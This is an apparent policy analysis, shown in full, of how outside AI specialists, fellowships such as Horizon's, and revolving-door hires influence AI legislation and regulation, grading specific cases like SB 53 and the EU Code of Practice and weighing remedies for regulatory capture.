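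There appears to be no published evaluation of an AI fellowship's effect on law that is independent of both the programme and its funders. The nearest equivalent covers the first three classes of TechCongress, whose fellows work on technology in general. Shorr presents it as independent in *Our first three years*, but TechCongress commissioned it with a gift from the Ford Foundation. It set out to learn what helps fellows contribute to their host offices, and did not test whether the fellowship changed any laws.

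TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, said in FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* that "the Zuckerberg hearings were a game changer". If he was right, Facebook's troubles did much to create demand for his fellows. Evidence of influence is scarce well beyond AI. *Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States* (Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) mapped 174 American programmes and noted how little data existed on their effects.

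A better test would compare the AI bills, amendments and letters from offices that got a Horizon fellow with those from offices that wanted one but were unsuccessful. Horizon reports that most of its fellows receive several offers, so every year some offices that want a fellow don't get one. The two groups would still differ, because fellows choose among their offers, but all the offices would have wanted a fellow. Horizon would have to share its list of the offices that made offers. The House could not supply much of the data, because it has no way of tracking who pays for outside fellows, according to *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, a report by the government watchdog POGO.

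### Secondees and former industry employees

Research on secondees mostly measures loyalty. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports on a 2011 survey sent to all 1,098 national experts then on secondment to the European Commission, about 400 of whom responded. On average, respondents felt more attached to the Commission than to their home governments, although those governments usually paid them and expected them back. Experts who thought the Commission treated them like permanent staff were especially likely to act in line with its role.

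Those answers are self-reported, and an expert who secretly worked for a home ministry would have good reason not to say so in a survey. In *Representative bureaucracy*, the same researchers, Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, also report an exception: experts from countries that wanted to keep more power at national level were more likely to see themselves as representing their government.

Studies of former industry employees can measure what officials did, because some agencies make thousands of similar decisions. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. They compiled 14 years of employment records for more than 250 accountants who reviewed companies' financial statements there. Review teams flagged errors 32% of the time when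 no member had worked for the company's auditor, but only 16% to 19% of the time when a member had. The effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the agency, and Toynbee suspects that it is unconscious.

Future employers may matter as well as past ones. *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (2018), a column by the researchers reposted on Naked Capitalism, reports that patent examiners granted considerably more patents to the firms that later hired them. The researchers think the examiners were most likely hoping for jobs. That explanation is fairly convincing because the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random.

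By contrast, some SEC lawyers who went on to defend companies against the agency had been tougher enforcers than their colleagues, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effects vary with the agency and with the job a person moves to.

This evidence applies more to testing AI models than to writing AI laws, because a statute is a single decision and nobody can calculate an error rate for its drafters. An evaluator at a safety institute who examines a former employer's model is in a position much like that of the SEC's accountants, and the American results are a reason to keep that person off the team testing the model for a few years.

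### Evidence in public comments

American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments before finishing a rule, which leaves a written record of who told them what. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

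Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, at least in public, though the data doesn't cover lobbying, testimony or private conversations with officials. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 organisations of various types accounted for more than half of it.

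The study could not show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the 40 proposals had not led to regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's earlier analysis of 854 federal rules on other subjects, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to protect the rule in court. A citation of an expert in an official document is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the expert changed the text.

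### The cases graded

The table applies the first four kinds of evidence to the main cases. It leaves out comparison because no case has a good comparison. A "strong" grade means that official documents or the people said to have been influenced confirm the influence. "Moderate" means there is good evidence of involvement, but something else could explain the text. "Weak" means the claim rests on little more than timing or a general similarity.

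| Claimed influence | Text | Timing | Accounts | Records | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110 | Partial match | Fits | RAND confirms it made recommendations | Drafts not public | Moderate |
| Independent experts on the EU Code of Practice | They led the drafting | Fits | The Commission credits them | Names on the title page | Strong |
| Outside experts on the EU's compute guidelines | Same two ways of counting | Fits | They commented on the guidelines | Their study is public | Moderate |
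| Specialists on the EU's 10^25 figure | Similar idea, source of the number unknown | Fits | None | None | Weak |
| California's working group on SB 53 | Close, apart from audits | Fits | The bill's author credits it | Committee analysis agrees | Strong |
| David Sacks on Executive Order 14409 | Review period reportedly cut | Fits | Press reports | Drafts not public | Moderate |
| Horizon fellow on the GAIN AI Act | Unknown | Fits | Office did not reply | None | Weak |
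| Safety institutes' tests on a binding rule | No known match | Unclear | None | None public | Weak |

Both cases graded strong come from open processes in which governments appointed experts and published their names. Influence is easier to prove when it is public, so the weaker grades elsewhere don't show that private advice matters less. The grade for the EU Code applies to the drafters as a group, and the evidence that any one of them wrote a particular clause is weak.

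Rough comparisons between governments give little evidence that technical staff produce laws. Britain has the best-staffed safety institute of the three but has passed no law on frontier models. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill without a working group like California's, although the assemblyman who wrote it had a computer science degree, so even that comparison is imperfect.

### Proposals that failed

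Most accounts of influence start with a finished law and look for the people behind it, which makes advisers seem more successful than they are. It is fairer to start with everything an adviser asked for and check how much was adopted. By that measure, RAND's Jeff Alstott got none of his six recommendations in full, and the European Commission's experts on compute did not get the higher threshold they wanted.

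California's legislature dropped independent audits from SB 53 even though the governor's experts and a legislative committee had backed outside checks. This fits Kao and Ji's finding that staff have the most effect on a bill early, before other members and interests start bargaining over it. The executive order did not include licensing, which Altman had suggested to senators.

Other rules were adopted but did not last. Anyone assessing RAND's influence in early 2025, just after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, would have found almost nothing left in force. By that autumn, a California statute included the order's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. An assessment of influence therefore depends partly on when it is made, and on whether it covers the rule itself or only the idea behind it.

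### Rival explanations

Company lobbying explains why these laws were weakened better than it explains why they exist. It helps explain the late cuts to SB 53, but not why the bill existed, since much of the industry would have preferred no state law. Still, companies had invented the safety frameworks that the bill required. When a specialist learned a practice at a company and then recommended it to officials, the specialist's influence is hard to separate from the company's.

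Public events explain the timing of government action well. ChatGPT's release came before nearly all the American proposals described here, and the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability began two months before Executive Order 14409. That alarm probably also explains why the order covers only cyber capabilities. But no public event explains details such as a threshold of 10^26 operations or the choice of a Korean War statute, and the influence of specialists remains the best explanation for those.

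Most of the final RAISE Act and parts of Executive Order 14110, such as the checks on foreign cloud customers, were copied from earlier texts. Copying is evidence for the influence of whoever wrote the original and against that of anyone who advised the later government. The person who first suggested the 10^26 figure may have had more effect on American AI law than any fellow, but nobody has established who that was.

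Politicians' own aims largely decide whether there is a law. Neither Governor Newsom nor Governor Hochul accepted the first frontier AI bill that reached them as written. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Newsom's working group existed, so he would probably have pursued a frontier AI bill in 2025 even without the working group's report. The report better explains why he chose a bill with more disclosure and fewer direct controls, which the governor was willing to sign.

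## Capture risks and proposed remedies

Specialists who decide the wording of a rule can favour particular interests. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies asked for. It also leaves out other groups that can pull a rule away from the public interest, such as foundations and political leaders. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds industries and professions that AI threatens. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies could all try to steer a central AI regulator.

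### How capture works

A funder with a stake in AI can gain influence without giving orders by paying the salaries of specialists who already share its views. The office that hosts them then hears one side of an argument from people it regards as neutral staff. The specialists may also avoid positions that would put the next grant at risk. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies do something similar with academics, supporting "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs".

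The prospect of a job in industry can affect even officials who have no outside funding. Someone who hopes to join an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, and that incentive grows as rules matter more to the companies. A think tank expert in the same study predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after". Research on financial enforcement lawyers suggests that some officials may instead be tougher to show off their skill, so the prospect of a job can make rules either weaker or stricter.

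Capture through shared background is slower. People who trained at the same laboratories and go to the same conferences tend to agree on which proposals are reasonable, and may never raise the others. An AI ethics researcher described asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and said a large percentage had.

Regulators also depend on companies for information. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to ask the developer what the model can do, and the developer can answer truthfully while choosing which results to share. Any dispute is then about figures that only the company can produce. The former congressional staffer compared this to challenging the military over its own statistics. Dickinson thinks AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology changes quickly and a few companies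 hold most of the knowledge and resources.

Political leaders control a testing body's budget, its director's job and its permission to publish. Staff who know this may soften a finding or not record it. The reported removal of Collin Burns from CAISI and the later halt to its reports show how leaders can use these powers, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, according to ABC News. Staff who fear such repercussions may also be cautious about what they write in an evaluation.

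### What policy experts said in 2024

The study by Wei and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find out which of these mechanisms matter in AI. Kevin Wei, a technology policy fellow at RAND, held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers, and four interviews were with people at European organisations. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant. Two co-authors then coded the transcripts independently.

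Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy in 13. Ten interviews covered industry's influence on academics, and nine covered how companies release or withhold information. The status of industry figures and influence over the media came up in seven interviews each. The revolving door was not among the most common answers, and the experts disagreed about how much it mattered. Some expected it to become a problem once governments had AI rules to enforce.

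Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the accusation that critics of AI safety advocates make most often. An economist thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps small companies out.

Most also did not think industry had captured American AI policy by then. They named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. People who disagree about the public interest will also disagree about whether someone has captured a rule.

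The counts measure how often experts raised a mechanism, not how much it changed policy. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted some answers. A bigger gap is that the study covered only corporate influence. Critics had accused RAND itself of carrying a foundation's priorities into government. RAND's donors funded the study, which was not designed to examine such influence.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is based on news coverage instead of interviews. The researchers searched 100 articles published around the final AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France for 27 patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 cases. The two most common patterns were shaping the public story, mostly by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading or contesting existing laws. The first fits what Wei's interviewees said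 about agenda-setting. But the count may underrepresent private influence, because journalists decide what to cover and can report a company's public statements much more easily than a private conversation with an official.

### Horizon and Open Philanthropy

The best-known dispute over fellows began in autumn 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies working on advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

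Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies besides Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. That overstates the case, since Horizon is a nonprofit and the money came from a foundation, but his proposed rule would apply to foundation-funded fellows too.

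Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the foundation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated its funders or grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

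The Senate offices mostly defended their independence. Heinrich's office said that senior staff always supervised its fellow, and Young's said that its fellow had little involvement in AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

The evidence on selection is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot's denial can still be true, because someone can be interested in a risk without believing it is likely. But a programme that advertises for people interested in catastrophic risk will probably attract many who think Congress should pay more attention to it.

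Good Ventures, the organisation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. The party balance is good evidence against any charge of partisanship, but weaker evidence against the complaint about a shared view of AI risk, because that view has supporters in both parties.

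Politico also uncovered a private proposal from Jeff Alstott of RAND, another organization funded by Open Philanthropy. On 19 April 2023, the day his boss Jason Matheny testified to senators, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of another philanthropic network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had seen it, and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was not yet final. Researchers often circulate drafts privately, but opponents cannot respond to a proposal they have not seen.

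David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He imagined a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a nominally independent foundation. This comparison fits Horizon better than Stretton's does, because its funder wants to advance a cause and may expect no profit. So far, the evidence supports concern about shared beliefs much more than about money.

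### Schmidt Futures and the White House science office

The financial conflict was stronger in an earlier case. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked in the White House science office. He had since become the office's chief of staff. Other staff had similar arrangements, and two more officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy organisation EPIC, sets out these findings.

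Schmidt was an early and substantial investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds military AI and had won government contracts. He had also invested in other AI companies. Moskovitz had promised to give his returns from Anthropic to charity, but Winters mentions no such promise from Schmidt.

At least one check worked when the science office's lawyers urged a staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. This suggests officials recognised the problem, though they evidently did not see every arrangement the same way.

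Winters does not identify a White House policy that changed because of these salaries. His stronger evidence concerns the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and whose members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission recommended large increases in federal AI spending, from which such companies could profit. Schmidt's 38-page disclosure of his financial interests was not available to the public. The commission opened its meetings and records only after EPIC sued and a court ordered it to.

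This account is one-sided. EPIC had opposed the commission in court, and Winters includes no response from Schmidt, Schmidt Futures or the White House. He proposes that Congress itself fund oversight and technical capacity, so that agencies don't need outside groups with conflicts of interest.

### Cruz's letters and Buchanan's assignment

In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz extended the complaint to all AI specialists on IPA assignments. In letters to federal agencies, he raised concerns that these fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". He named Moskovitz and accused large AI companies of using the Biden administration to advance an anti-competitive agenda from the inside.

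In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used government records to examine one such assignment, Benjamin Buchanan's. He had come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Jason Matheny founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

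These links are real, but together they do not support Cruz's allegation. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so the foundation's money did not cover his work in the White House. Anthropic sent its letter after Biden left office, so the letter shows that the company liked the policy but not that it had asked for it. Many national security officials wanted the same restrictions for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

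Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. But he was on leave from a centre that depended on one donor, which weakens his defence. He could have had a reason to consider that donor's views even while the government paid for his time, though there is no evidence that he did.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally if Anthropic does well, but his charity does, and it can then make more grants, including for work on AI policy.

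### Who went to work for AI companies

According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), David Sacks wrote on X in March 2026, while he was still the White House's AI czar, that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. Two former officials did join the company in 2025. They were Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council.

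They were not typical, however. Pirate Wires reviewed the careers of 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined the AI industry. Others set up policy groups. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (July 2026) described a forum whose fellows would brief lawmakers, with former senior officials as advisers. These people have stayed close to lawmaking without joining a developer, though their new employers also have donors.

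Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts many more people, listing 98 former senior Biden staff who have gone to companies in the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, keeps the list. The two findings are compatible because the list includes senior staff from every part of the executive branch, whether or not they worked on AI, and jobs at Amazon and Meta, which have many businesses besides AI. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have forced out some career officials who had planned to stay.

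Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) argues that companies hire these officials to win lax rules and government contracts. Former Biden officials had few allies in the Trump administration, so any benefit would mostly come later, if Democrats regained the White House. The group expects many of the officials it lists to hold power again if that happens.

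Trump's officials have made similar moves. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll to work on the use of AI in national security two months after he left the Pentagon as Army secretary (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). People have also moved from industry into the administration, including Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI who had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs more than 100 AI companies. The Revolving Door Project complains in *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) that Sacks remained a special government employee until well over 130 days after his appointment. But the 130-day legal limit counts days worked in a year, so the length of his appointment does not by itself show that he exceeded it.

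Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an outside adviser, helped lead the California working group whose report shaped SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, 14 months after the report (Dastin 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Nothing public suggests that he had the job in mind in 2025. His group's advice on outside assessments was also stricter than the final law.

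The clearest example of a former official working against a rule is Cédric O of France, whom two people interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned independently. He criticized technology companies while in government, but after co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. His case suggests that an official's past views are a poor guide to what he will do for a new employer.

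### Opposite charges of bias

Critics disagree about which way outside specialists push the law. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pass only one law on AI before losing interest. If he was right, a fellow who persuaded Congress to put catastrophic risk first would have displaced another issue.

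This worry fits some texts better than others. The four risks named in the EU Code of Practice do not include discrimination, although the AI Act addresses it elsewhere, in rules for systems used in hiring and other sensitive decisions. Executive Order 14110, which critics cite most often as the work of this network, covered both discrimination and weapons. Congress has not passed any major law on frontier AI, so its attention may be so limited that neither side has got what it wanted.

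Raji also argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could afford to comply. Levine answered that rules for frontier models put costs on the richest developers and spare start-ups. He is right about most of the rules that followed, since their compute and revenue thresholds exempt small companies. Raji's argument is stronger for licensing, where a government decides who may compete. But the closest measure to licensing so far, the Commerce Department's export restriction of June 2026, applied to Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

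*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that technical expertise from industry makes rules weaker. According to the paper, companies present capability evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks but too new to put into binding law. In its response to SB 1047, Anthropic argued that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then becomes the priority, and companies pay for much of it. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire has nothing left to burn.

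They examine the practices themselves, not the people who bring them into government, and they do not argue that evaluations are useless. But a specialist who learned to evaluate models at a company may recommend the company's approach in good faith and leave out stricter alternatives. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar complaint about the US safety institute's 2024 testing agreements. It sees them as a sign that industry-centred expertise was leading the government, and notes that much of the industry then fought SB 1047.

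Voluntary frameworks did not prevent SB 53 from becoming law, but the law lets companies set their own thresholds, which is close to what Yew and Judge would predict.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that giving offices more technical expertise sometimes makes the most extreme regulation less likely. Whether that is capture or good advice depends on whether the abandoned proposals would have worked, which is very hard to find out afterwards.

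### Remedies and what they cost

No single reform would deal with all of these mechanisms.

| Remedy | Works best against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding of fellows | Donors' influence over salaries | Future jobs |
| Disclosure | Hidden donors | Influence that is already public |
| Recusal | Past employers and financial stakes | Shared beliefs |
| Divestment | Personal profit | Loyalty to a former employer |
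| Cooling-off periods | The prospect of a job | Shared background |
| Mixed panels | Shared background | Political pressure |
| Publication of findings | Political pressure and secrecy | Donors' choice of people |

Public funding would be fairly cheap. At Horizon's standard package, a cohort the size of its 2026 one would cost about $5.3 million a year before training, roughly half of CAISI's annual allocation. But Congress might pay only ordinary staff salaries and lose candidates who had offers from AI companies. Political leaders could also cut the programme or interfere in selection, which would replace a donor's influence with their own. Buchanan's assignment suggests a compromise in which the home organisation keeps paying the usual salary and the government reimburses it. Zwetsloot would prefer offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower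 them.

Of the proposed remedies, disclosure would probably deter the fewest recruits. A few people might turn down a fellowship to avoid being listed beside a controversial donor, but most Horizon fellows already appear on its website. Disclosure should cover the fellow's previous employer and the original donors as well as the organisation that pays the salary, because a scientific society or a new nonprofit can otherwise hide the donors. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Disclosure also leaves an office with only one AI specialist just as dependent on that person.

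Recusal works well when an evaluator has a clear financial interest in a company or used to work there. Research on accountants at the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggests that evaluators should not test a former employer's products for three to five years. This would be difficult for a small testing body, because only a handful of companies train people in the relevant work, and a former OpenAI researcher who could not test OpenAI's models would be much less useful.

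POGO's stricter rule, that fellows avoid any issue in which their funder has a policy interest, would bar nearly everyone Horizon places in AI posts from working on AI. Few specialists would accept a fellowship on those terms. A narrower rule could let fellows explain the technology and comment on drafts, but stop them from writing a clause that their funder has campaigned for. Ethics offices would also need to know the industry better, and training their staff would not deter any recruits. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that these offices review AI and other technology jobs less rigorously than jobs in older industries, because the staff do not know what the jobs involve.

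An official with shares in a large public company can easily divest. Someone from a start-up may own shares that are hard to sell, and most people from industry would give up unvested stock worth more than a government salary. The US Tech Force lets participants keep such stock for this reason, and a strict rule would exclude many of the engineers the government most wants. It makes more sense to require divestment from people who write or enforce AI rules than from those who build software for a benefits agency.

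Cooling-off periods would probably deter specialists with the most technical skills from joining government. A lawyer can leave government for many kinds of work, but someone whose skill is testing frontier models has few other employers to choose from. A leader of an American advocacy group compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. A two-year ban on joining any AI company could cost a model tester more than the government job had paid. It might also remove the incentive some officials have to impress future employers by enforcing rules firmly.

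A ban limited to working on the rule or company that the person dealt with would do less damage. The government could also pay people during the waiting period, which would cost up to about $200,000 a year for a senior federal specialist. Long bans suit senior officials such as Driscoll better, because they have more influence to sell and usually have more choice of jobs.

Mixed panels lose few recruits because members can keep their existing jobs. Their main drawback is the time they take, which matters when models change every few months. A panel also needs members who disagree with each other. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, but 12 of its 13 members are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to the Revolving Door Project. More industry specialists would add knowledge but not correct the imbalance.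 A civil rights researcher such as Raji and a specialist in catastrophic risk with no AI investments would each probably question assumptions the current members share.

Publishing findings is the best protection against political pressure, because leaders find it harder to suppress a result if people know when to expect it. It also lets outsiders check what companies have told the government, and it should help with recruitment, since researchers like to have public work to show future employers. But where testing is voluntary, a developer may refuse to share an unreleased model if it expects bad publicity. Even the British institute often keeps its evaluation results private for security and commercial reasons. Congress could require CAISI to publish a short summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed, but it would probably have to make testing compulsory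 too.
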